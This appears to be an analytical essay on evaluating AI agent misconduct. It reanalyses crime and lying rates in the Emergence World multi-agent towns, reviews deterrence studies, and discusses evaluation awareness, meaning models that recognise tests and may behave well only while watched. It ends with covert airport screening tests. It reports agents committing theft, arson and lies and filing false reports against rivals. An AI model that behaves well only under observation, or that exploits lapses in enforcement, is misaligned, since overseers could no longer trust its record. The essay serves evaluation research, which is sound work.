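| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 56.4% | 64.7% | 18 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 82.1% | 100% | 360 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 76.9% | 94.1% | 281 |

The GPT-5-mini town's 21.4% tool coverage is 25 of the 117 non-criminal tools. The building percentages for all five towns fit a total of 17 buildings, so only four buildings in the GPT-5-mini town had visits from three or more agents. *Emergence World* attributes the low coverage in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns to their early collapse. Early collapse can't be the whole reason, because the Grok town collapsed sooner and its agents still used more than twice as many tools and buildings as those in the GPT-5-mini town.

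The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, although proposals reached the town hall. Article 2 of the town's constitution requires agents to take part in proposals and calls non-participation a violation of civic duty. All ten agents were therefore breaking a written rule by doing nothing, but the crime count doesn't cover that rule.

### Crimes per what?

Dividing violations by actions lets us compare a small town with a busy one. *Emergence World* reports a violation rate of 0.4% of actions for the GPT-5-mini town, close to the rates for the GPT-5-mini agents (0.5%) and Grok agents (0.4%) in the mixed town. The GPT-5-mini town had about one crime for every 90 in the Grok town, but its published rate per action was about a twelfth of the Grok town's 4.6%.

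The 0.4% is hard to interpret because it is unclear which count it is based on. If it is based on the two crimes, the whole town took only about 500 actions, or seven per agent per day. If it is based on the 23 actions flagged by the language-model classifier, which also counted threats, failed attempts and mentions of crimes, the town took about 5,750 actions.

The totals favour the second reading. The five towns together logged 70,489 actions, and the published rates imply about 16,700 for the mixed town. If the rates for the single-model towns were based on crime counts, that would leave about 36,000 actions for the Claude town, twice as many per agent as its risk-taker, Kade, took. If they were based on flags, it would leave just under 20,000, which is close to Kade's pace. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the paper describes its rates as counts of explicit violation tools.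 Someone with the logs could check it quickly.

On that reading, the GPT-5-mini agents were fairly busy, each taking about 80 actions per day, compared with about 120 for Kade. Their crime rate was then about 0.03% of actions, far below the published figure. Inactivity would have to mean something narrower than doing little, because an agent can spend all day writing diary entries and checking its to-do list without going near a person or building it could harm.

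A rate per opportunity addresses this directly. For punching, an opportunity could be any turn on which another agent is within reach. For theft, that agent must also hold credits. Suppose two towns each have two thefts in 5,000 actions, but agents in one have 2,500 chances to steal and agents in the other have 50. The rate per action is 0.04% in both, while the rates per opportunity are 0.08% and 4%. *Emergence World* doesn't report opportunities, but Emergence AI could probably calculate them, because the platform tracks which agents are in the same place, as shown by the list of companions in each agent's prompt.

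Opportunities also need a definition for each rule, and a poor definition can hide the problem again. Almost every turn spent near a building is a chance to commit arson, but few of those turns offer any reason to. An evaluator would do well to report simpler measures alongside the rate:

- The number of actions per agent per day shows whether the agents were running at all.
- The range of tools and places they tried shows how much of the world they encountered.
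- The tasks they finished, such as passing a proposal or recharging before their energy ran out, show whether they were competent enough for their restraint to mean much.

The GPT-5-mini town does badly on the last two. Its two crimes are weak evidence of how the same model would behave with better survival skills or with a job that took it all over town.

### Four models in one town

In the fifth town, Claude ran two agents, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three. *Emergence World* compares each model's violation rate there with its rate in the town where it ran every agent.

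| Model | Characters in the mixed town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade, Lovely | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. The paper uses the term "normative drift" for the general pattern in which an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. When a model's rate is lower in the mixed town than in its own, the paper calls this "normative suppression", and it suggests that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. The launch post claims the opposite happened to the Claude agents, which it says picked up coercive tactics from their neighbours.

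The paper describes those neighbours inconsistently. It attributes Grok's improvement to the "surrounding low-violation majority", but when it praises the Claude agents for continuing their research, it says they were exposed to a "high-violation majority". Most agents in the town had few violations, and two had very many. An explanation that can be based on either group will fit a change in either direction, so the drop and the rise can't both count as confirmation of it.

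The counts are also uncertain. The launch post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, 115 more than the total of the per-agent figures. The paper mentions 56 fires in its account of Flora's arson campaign, while the per-agent figures give 28 for Flora and 55 for the whole town.

The comparison has a bigger problem if the rates for the single-model towns come from classifier flags, because the mixed-town rates come from tool calls. Dividing recorded crimes by the implied number of actions gives about 2.0% for the Grok town, 3.6% for the Gemini town and 0.03% for the GPT-5-mini town. Grok's rate would still be lower in the mixed town, but by a factor of about five instead of ten. Gemini's would rise slightly, from 3.6% to 4.2%, so its "modest suppression" would disappear. GPT-5-mini's would rise more than tenfold, although that is based on two crimes in the single-model town and five violations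 in the mixed town, four of them by Horizon.

### Why Grok's rate fell

Grok's drop is too large to be explained by a few lucky actions. Its three agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. They would have committed about 105 at a rate of 4.6%, and about 46 even at 2.0%. Something differed between the two towns, but the neighbours' norms are only one possible explanation.

The roles also differed between the towns. Grok played all ten characters in its own town, including the confrontational Anchor, but Gemini played Anchor in the mixed town. This could matter a lot, because in two of the experiments by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, where Grok played everyone, Anchor committed 90% and 86% of the crimes. If crime in the original Grok town had been that concentrated and all agents equally active, the other nine characters would have had an average crime rate between 0.5% and 0.7%. Giving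 Anchor to another model would then account for nearly all of the fall in Grok's rate to 0.4%, without any influence from neighbours.

Crime in the original town was probably more evenly spread. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and Kade, run by Grok, had a rate of 3.6%, not far below the town's average. Roles therefore may not explain the whole drop. The paper argues that violation rates follow the model and not the role, citing Kade, whose rate was 0.07% when run by Claude in the mixed town. That comparison shows that the model matters, but roles may matter too, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates ranging from 0.6% for Anchor to 7.8% for Flora.

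Each Grok agent also had fewer Grok agents to fight with in the mixed town, two instead of the nine in their own town. The published log of the Grok town begins with Blackbox punching Anchor, and Anchor punching back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits and Anchor threatened her in response. If Grok agents fought only each other, and did so in proportion to how many were around, this difference alone would lower the rate from 4.6% to about 1%. That would be a real effect of the population, and an operator would want to know about it, but retaliation could produce it without any agent adopting a norm.

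Deaths also make the crime figures harder to interpret. Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, which the paper interprets as possible saturation or "internal restraint". According to the launch post, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes and fewer to rob. The Grok town's rate covers only the few days before all its agents were dead. A fair comparison would use the same days in both towns and count only the agents still alive.

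Crime counts also vary between runs of the same setup. In their second experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the same model, roles and rules five times and recorded 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes. Emergence AI published rates by model for only one mixed town.

Normative suppression remains possible, and it would differ from chilled exploration because nobody in these towns punished crime. But the published data fit several other explanations about equally well, and having fewer Grok characters, with fewer Grok opponents, seems enough to produce most of the drop.

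### Kade's three violations

The evidence that living with other models made Claude agents misbehave comes from one episode. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and set fire to the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from Flora twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

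Three violations in the pair's 8,168 actions give a rate of 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.008% to 0.11%. The paper doesn't give an action total for the all-Claude town, but it was probably between 18,000 and 20,000, based on both Kade's pace and the subtraction above. By the rule of three, zero violations in that many actions give an upper bound of about 0.016%. The two ranges overlap, so both towns could have the same underlying rate, such as 0.01%.

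Treating the actions as independent makes the difference look more convincing than it is. If Claude's rate were the same in both towns, the chance of all three violations falling in the mixed town would be about 3%. But all three came from one quarrel with one neighbour on one day, and the chance of a single event falling in the mixed town would be about 30%. Comparing Kade only with itself further weakens the evidence for a difference, because its 1,826 actions without a violation in the Claude town put an upper bound of 0.16% on its rate there, more than twice its rate in the mixed town.

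The details of the episode are more informative than the rates. Kade took credits only from the agent that had burned down its home, which looks like retaliation. If it had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable, it would probably have stolen again, or stolen from someone who had done it no harm. Nobody in the all-Claude town gave Kade anything to retaliate for, so the zero there and the three here measure behavior under different provocation.

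Dividing by total actions probably makes Claude's rate look too low in the mixed town as well. Its two agents took about half of all the actions there, and both were still active when only three agents remained, so a good part of their 8,168 actions came when each had at most two neighbours. During the violent period, their rate per encounter with an agent that had wronged them must have been higher than 0.04%.

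Lying changed in the other direction. Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies in their own town but none in the mixed town, where seven or eight would be expected at the same rate. The audit cleared all four deception flags against them in the mixed town, where they had truthfully offered credits for votes. *Emergence World* concludes that soft violations, like crimes, depend on the model. This held within the mixed town, where Gemini agents told ten of the 12 confirmed lies, but not across towns, since all of the Claude agents' confirmed lies were in their own town.

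It is too early to call this normative suppression of dishonesty. The 18 lies came from about four episodes, and at the same rate of episodes per action, two Claude agents would have had a nearly one in five chance of having no such episodes in the mixed town. The two characters may also not have been the ones that lied in the Claude town.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Blackbox, Anvil and Genome were Grok agents in both the Grok town and the mixed town, so anyone with the logs can compare their rates in the two towns over the same days without running a new simulation. If their rates were already near 0.4% in the Grok town, there is no drop to explain. If their rates there were near 4.6%, the role explanation fails and some effect of the population becomes much more likely.

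Repeated runs would test whether chance explains the difference between the Grok and mixed towns, counting each town as one observation. With three towns of each kind, chance alone would put every mixed-town rate below every Grok-town rate one time in 20, and with five of each, one time in 252. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* describes Emergence AI's second round as seven identical worlds run by different agents for 16 days, with staged shocks such as phishing attacks. That design covers more populations but, as described, doesn't repeat any of them.

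Emergence AI could test how much a model's rate depends on its characters by rotating the models through the ten roles, so that Grok sometimes plays Flora and Gemini sometimes plays Blackbox. If Flora stays violent whichever model runs it, the 91% figure is mostly due to that character's instructions or position in the town, but if the violence moves with Gemini to other roles, it is due to the model.

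Researchers could test the norm explanation by placing Claude agents in two different towns. In the first, scripted neighbours would rob and punch one another but leave the agent alone. In the second, the neighbours would be peaceful except for one that burns down the agent's home. Both agents should get the same number of chances to steal, from victims holding the same number of credits. An agent that learns norms by watching should begin stealing from anyone in the first town, while an agent that retaliates should steal only in the second town, and only from the arsonist.

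## Agents that learn under punishment: compliance or abandoned exploration

Nobody punished crime in the *Emergence World* towns, so they can't show how punishment affects a violation count, but an older study can. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2022) describes groups of agents that learned to punish one another for breaking a taboo. The agents were small neural networks without language. They began by acting at random and improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior toward whatever earns it more reward. They were much simpler than today's language-model agents, but the researchers logged violations and punishments separately, so the study shows what can explain a fall in punishments.

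### A taboo on berries

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, spend 1,000 time steps looking for berries on a small map. Berries come in 24 colors, and eating one normally earns four points. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats earns only one point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has little chance of working out which one poisoned it.

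Agents can also fire a "punishing beam", which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of color that the other agents can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and gives the shooter a net gain of 15 points instead of a loss.

The researchers compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the pink berry, and a taboo on both the pink berry and a harmless teal one. They call the taboo on the teal berry a "silly rule". They trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

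Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berry. With one or two taboos they did, and the groups ended up with more points even after subtracting those lost to punishment. Midway through training, groups that also had a silly taboo were ahead of those with only the useful one. The researchers attribute this to the second taboo producing more violators to practice on. They reason that punishing is the same skill whichever berry the target ate, so agents became good at it sooner, and prompt punishment then taught everyone to avoid the pink berry. With one taboo, more punishment early on went with much less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

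### What a fall in punishments can mean

In both conditions with taboos, the number of marked agents that were punished rose steeply and then fell. Agents could have complied by eating fewer taboo berries. Enforcers could also have stopped punishing violators, since chasing them takes time that could be spent eating. Or agents could have foraged much less, for example by standing still, and so eaten fewer berries of every kind. Other measurements can distinguish these explanations.

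| Reason for fewer punishments | Taboo berries eaten | Punishments per taboo berry | Other berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Fall | Steady | Steady or rising |
| Idle enforcers | Steady or rising | Fall | Steady |
| Abandoned foraging | Fall | Steady | Fall |

Agents ate fewer taboo berries as punishments fell, which is evidence that the drop in punishments was not due to idle enforcers. Agents also spent less time marked, but Köster and colleagues point out that this measure is ambiguous. It falls when agents obey the taboo, but also when enforcers get quicker at shooting violators, which removes their marks sooner.

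*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, notes that agents could avoid poison by standing still or moving slowly, and that the group's total reward would reveal this. Total reward was higher with taboos than without, so the agents had not simply stopped eating. But the paper also lists slower movement as a possible reason why the silly rule's advantage in total reward disappeared late in training, although groups with the silly rule still ate less poison. Some of the avoidance may therefore have been general caution.

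Agents that forage energetically can still miss out on points by avoiding the teal berry, which is harmless and worth four points. Since a punishment deducts 35 points, eating the berry is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. Agents among skilled enforcers therefore do better to avoid it. If the enforcers vanished, agents that kept avoiding it would miss four points per berry, and an agent that never ate one would never learn that the punishment had stopped.

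To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed each one alone in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with taboos still avoided the taboo berries, so their restraint did not depend on seeing an enforcer. That is reassuring, but the researchers had switched learning off for these tests. The results therefore can't show how long the restraint would last if agents could eat a forbidden berry, escape punishment and learn from it.

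### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what has gone well and avoids what has gone badly collects no further data on the things it avoids. If a bad experience was bad luck, the learner never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one or a cold one.

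Suppose a forbidden action usually earns an agent 2 points, but one time in ten the agent is caught and loses 10 points instead. The action is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 points on average, so an agent that maximizes its average points should keep taking it. Now suppose the agent quits for good as soon as its running average turns negative. A punishment in the first five tries makes it quit, because the earlier gains total at most 8 points. If the first punishment comes on the sixth try, the five earlier gains cancel it exactly and the agent continues. The chance of at least one punishment in the first five tries is 1 − 0.9^5, so about 41% of such agents quit by then. Others quit later, after several punishments close together. Treating the running total as a random walk gives the share that eventually quits as 5/9, or about 56%.

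The opposite mistake, repeating a losing action, corrects itself. An action that loses 2 points nine times in ten and gains 10 the rest of the time is worth −0.8 on average. A lucky first try may keep an agent going for a while, but as it keeps trying, its observed average eventually turns negative and it stops.

An evaluator who watched 100 agents face the first choice once a day would record about ten punishments on the first day and between four and five a day in the long run. The number would fall because 56 agents had stopped breaking the rule after bad luck, while the other 44 would still be breaking it at every opportunity. The evaluator could mistake this decline for growing respect for the rule.

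The agents that quit have clean records, but those records don't show what they would do without the penalty. An agent that never tries the action again will stay clean, but one that retries it at one opportunity in a hundred may relapse. If it was punished only on its first try, five unpunished tries, which take about 500 opportunities, bring its average payoff from the action back to zero. From then on it breaks the rule every time. A test with 200 opportunities would probably record one or two of the early retries, but has a 13% chance of recording none.

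Real learning agents seldom quit an action completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias toward underestimating an action remains when a learner only tries it less often. According to Denrell and March, slower learning or less reliable memory weakens this bias but also keeps learners longer on actions that really are bad.

### Sanctions among language-model agents

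Agents built on language models usually aren't retrained during a simulation, so a punishment can influence them only through what they read in their prompts and memories. Punishment delivered this way appears to have little effect on some agents.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared several ways of handling crime in their rebuilt version of the Emergence town, running each five times. In two conditions, agents could report crimes, and proven offenders received a sanction. Proof came either from witnesses, who often failed to provide it, or from a signed record of every action. In another condition, the software blocked every call to a crime tool.

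| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Refused attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 0 |
| Sanctions, proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 0 |
| Sanctions, proof from a signed record | 260 | 9 | 0 |
| Crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 | 37 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without, though runs of the same condition varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Crime by Anchor, whose instructions call for conflict, rose with sanctions, while crime by the other nine agents fell.

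Few victims walked to the police station to report a crime, so the researchers ran another experiment in which agents could report from anywhere. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that experiment, but the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's instructions asked for conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict.

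The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof came from witnesses and 11 when it came from the signed record. They had received only three sanctions among them, so personal experience of punishment can explain little of their restraint. They were more likely deterred by seeing what happened to Anchor, or by reading in their prompts that a reported crime would always be proven. If so, they explored less because they expected punishment. With only five runs per condition, this evidence is only suggestive. The researchers also designed the blocking system that performed best, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

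Punishment could also reduce the number of violations simply by leaving few agents in the system. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing marketers, chatbots and fishing fleets. They made half the agents in each group badly behaved, in some cases by training the models on unrelated material such as bad medical advice. Any agent that was reported was removed immediately. The badly behaved agents filed false reports against competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot worlds the good agents disappeared nearly as fast as the bad ones.

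Rule-breakers may also go where nobody punishes them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a game in which agents can pay into a shared pot or keep their money and still benefit from what others pay in. Agents chose between two institutions, and in one of them members could spend one token to take three from another member. According to the summary in *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models trained to reason at length chose the institution without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated. Good conduct in the institution with punishment therefore depends partly on which agents joined it.

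Punishment can also deter enforcers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which some agents were told to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, cheating became almost universal, and agents that punished cheaters were themselves punished for it. An evaluator who counted only punished cheaters could mistake such a society for an honest one.

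The same review raises a doubt about the whole method. The model's training data probably covers public goods games, so an agent told in its prompt that it is playing one may behave as the textbooks describe, or as it expects the experimenters to want.

### Good conduct during a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It creates the same problem for evaluators as chilled exploration, because a model may behave well only while it believes somebody is watching. Safety training could produce this pattern because it makes answers that graders dislike less likely, often in settings that resemble tests. A model could therefore learn to avoid misconduct in general or only where somebody seems to be grading.

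*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

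These scores measure what models can recognize when asked, but not how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. They add that awareness can distort results in either direction, since a model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions there have no real consequences.

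*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with downloadable weights and found an internal signal in each that separates tests from other use. The developers of the Olmo models also release intermediate versions, so the researchers could follow the signal through training in those models. It was present before the models learned to follow instructions, grew during the next stage and then leveled off. When the researchers artificially altered the signal, the effect on the models' behavior grew at every stage. Later training may therefore strengthen the link between recognizing a test and acting on it.

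In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report published with the model, Anthropic declined to give full results for three scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations and, in effect, treated the score as missing data instead of reporting a low number.

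A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an analysis of the model's internal activity during behavioral tests. The model appeared to consider that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only internally, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while 9.4% were unclear. Someone who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with signs of awareness, excluding the unclear ones.

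The evidence on behavior is less alarming so far. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior. This may become harder to check if models can control what their written reasoning contains, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at doing so.

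### Tests that separate the explanations

If an agent has a clean record under punishment, an evaluator can change the conditions and see whether the record stays clean.

| Reason for the clean record | Raise the reward for breaking the rule | Announce that the penalty is off | Remove the penalty silently | Can the agent do it when authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | No change | No change | No change | Yes |
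| Weighing gain against risk | Violations once the gain is large enough | Violations soon | No change until the agent tries it | Yes |
| Hot stove effect | Little change | Depends on whether the agent uses the news | No change, or a slow relapse | Yes |
| Inability | No change | No change | No change | No |

In practice, the evaluator runs the test in the last column first, because the other tests mean little if the agent can't perform the act. The evaluator can give the agent explicit permission to perform it in a sealed simulation and see whether it succeeds.

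Varying the reward for breaking a rule tests whether an agent weighs that reward against the expected penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried this by removing the influence points that crime earned. Crime fell in three of six paired comparisons and rose in the other three. By their rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points against an expected penalty of at most 69, so an agent maximizing only points should have intimidated others constantly. Most of the agents rarely did, and the one that did so most was following its instructions. A better test would use several reward levels, because an agent that weighs reward against penalty should start breaking the rule near the point where the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

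Counting attempts adds information and takes little extra work. All five runs had zero crimes with the crime tools blocked, but Anchor made 36 of the 37 refused attempts. Even the attempt count understates what agents would do without the block, since their prompts said the tools would not work and some agents may have seen no point in trying.

Suspending enforcement is the most direct test, but it seems rare. Yehia and colleagues reviewed studies of authority and sanctions among language-model agents and found none that withdrew enforcement mid-simulation to see whether compliance lasted. Hyland-Wood and colleagues came close in an experiment on cheating platform operators. They split the agents among three organizations, one of which ran the system that blocked crimes. In some runs, that organization secretly stopped checking its own four agents, whose prompts still said that crime tools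 were blocked. In five runs, one of the four, Anchor, committed 71 crimes, while the other three committed none.

This result separates Anchor from the other three agents but doesn't explain the behavior of those three. They may not have been inclined to commit crimes, or they may have believed the prompt and never discovered that the tools worked. Telling them truthfully that the block was off would help to distinguish these explanations. The evaluator should do this only where the agents can't cause real harm, because the test is meant to find out whether they will commit crimes.

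Evaluation awareness complicates all of these tests. A model told that penalties are off may see an obvious trap and behave especially well. Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores next to safety results, so that readers can see how recognizable the test was. Comparing the model's behavior on versions of the test it finds more and less recognizable would also help.

### Is deterred conduct safe conduct?

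While the deterrent lasts, the reason for good conduct doesn't matter to potential victims, who are equally well off whether agents refrain from stealing out of honesty or fear. The hot stove effect can also make restraint outlast the penalty. In the berry experiment, deterrence helped the agents too, because avoiding the pink berry made them better off even though they never worked out for themselves that it was poisonous.

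The agent's record can't show whether the deterrent will last in deployment, where enforcement may be weaker or the agent may discover that nobody checks. Making the agent better at learning norms won't necessarily help. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for AI systems with "normative competence", the ability to detect social sanctions, connect them to particular behavior and adjust. An agent that is good at this and has no other reason to obey would also notice when the sanctions stop.

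Deterred agents may also switch to something that the rules don't yet punish. In one run of the rebuilt town, the software allowed a fixed number of intimidations and blocked any more. After the agents reached that limit, they started punching.

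## Airport screening: planted weapons and the measured miss rate

Punishment affects how often agents attempt violations, but an evaluator also needs to know how many violations the recorder misses. An evaluator can estimate this by seeding, which means planting known violations and counting how many the recorder catches. Airports do this with fake bombs and weapons.

### The tests of 2015 and later

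The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening at about 450 US airports. In 2015, testers posing as passengers tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through its checkpoints. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, for ABC News, that the checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. In one test, a man set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

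The tests came from the office of John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. Roth neither confirmed nor corrected the count in his public testimony because the results were classified. In *TSA: Security Gaps*, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports tested, though ABC had written of dozens of airports. If all 70 tests took place at those eight airports, at least five of the airports caught nothing, since there were only three catches.

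The two accounts also differ on who the testers were. ABC called them Red Teams, and the TSA's head had told Congress in 2013 that Red Team members knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide things better than the best terrorists. If such experts carried the items, the rate of 3 in 70 would understate how often a checkpoint stops an ordinary smuggler. But Roth testified that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that playing down the rigor of the tests would be misleading. His account is the better evidence because his office ran the tests.

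Screeners did somewhat better in the next round of tests. In 2017, a source familiar with the classified report told ABC that checkpoints had failed more than half the time and that a figure of 80% was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). CBS News put the failure rate above 70%, according to FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*. Neither figure came with the number of tests.

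Later reports kept the miss rates secret. The public version of *Aviation Security* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, omits the results of the TSA's own covert tests but discloses that in 2015 the TSA had found deficiencies in how it ran them. In *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), the DHS inspector general again reported weaknesses but classified the details. Secrecy makes sense here because a published miss rate could help an attacker choose a method, but it also keeps the public from knowing whether detection has improved since 2017.

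### What 3 in 70 implies

At a detection rate of 3 in 70, or 4.3%, a checkpoint that caught nothing could have missed up to 68 violations, at 95% confidence. At the 20% detection rate suggested by the 2017 leak, this upper bound falls to 13.

Three catches are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 70 is about 0.9% to 12%. The bound on hidden items is more than 330 at the lowest rate in that range and 23 at the highest. The calculation also assumes that real smugglers' items are as hard to find as the planted ones and that misses are independent. Misses aren't independent if the scanner can't detect a particular bomb design.

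The figure of 68 is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. US checkpoints screened about 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, and covert tests measure the detection rate but not how many of those passengers carried a bomb. A year without a bombing is therefore poor evidence that checkpoints catch bombs. Perhaps hardly anyone tried, and some would-be attackers may have stayed away because they expected better screening than Roth's auditors found.

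Covert tests can also show where detection fails. The man with the explosive on his back got through even though he set off the metal detector, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. An earlier audit of checked baggage, in 2014, found no improvement since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment. It also found that the TSA could not independently check whether its explosive-detection machines were working to the required standard.

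### False weapons on the screen

A few dozen covert tests can't show how well each officer performs. Many airports measure this with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a common version, in which software merges a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The officer sees a single picture and decides whether it contains a threat. An officer who flags a planted threat learns immediately that it was fictional, and the system records each hit or miss. At many airports, European rules require officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

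At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the planted images. Planted images test only whether an officer recognizes a threat in a picture of a bag, while a covert test also depends on the body scanner, the follow-up search and whether staff obey procedures. The 88% rate is therefore compatible with a US checkpoint catching 4% of covert testers. If a scanner raises an alarm for half of the items hidden on people's bodies and officers find half of those in a pat-down, the checkpoint catches 25% of the hidden items, even if the officer at the X-ray screen catches every planted image.

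Planted images may also be easier to spot than real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from the airport's machines, and 34% were rated unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse. When the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images were unrealistic, compared with 8% when it put the weapon in a bag.

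The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how well officers detect real threats, but visibly unrealistic images can't have inflated it by much. Officers caught 88% of all the images, so even if they caught every unrealistic one, they must also have caught 82% of the realistic ones. Differences the raters couldn't see could cause a larger error. Screeners seldom encounter a real bomb, so they may not know what one looks like on an X-ray, and officers might respond to artificial features without being aware of them.

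The hit rate is more reliable as a way to compare officers than as an absolute number. Officers who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

Airports also use projection to keep officers alert during a job in which almost nothing happens. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting gave no better detection than having two people read each scan.

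### Rare targets

Frequent planting changes how people search, because it makes targets less rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2005 with volunteers who searched displays somewhat like what baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

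Trained officers also miss more threats when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study by Wolfe and colleagues in which airport screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners spotted threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain part of this, since the two better sets came last. But Becker and colleagues randomized the order in a similar experiment with students, and 50 extra displays with planted targets still made the students better at finding ordinary targets.

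*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people are more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other objects does not change consistently. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The shift toward "nothing there" was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be weaker than the pooled average.

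Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, whereas real bombs in luggage are far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets using data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

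### Hasty answers

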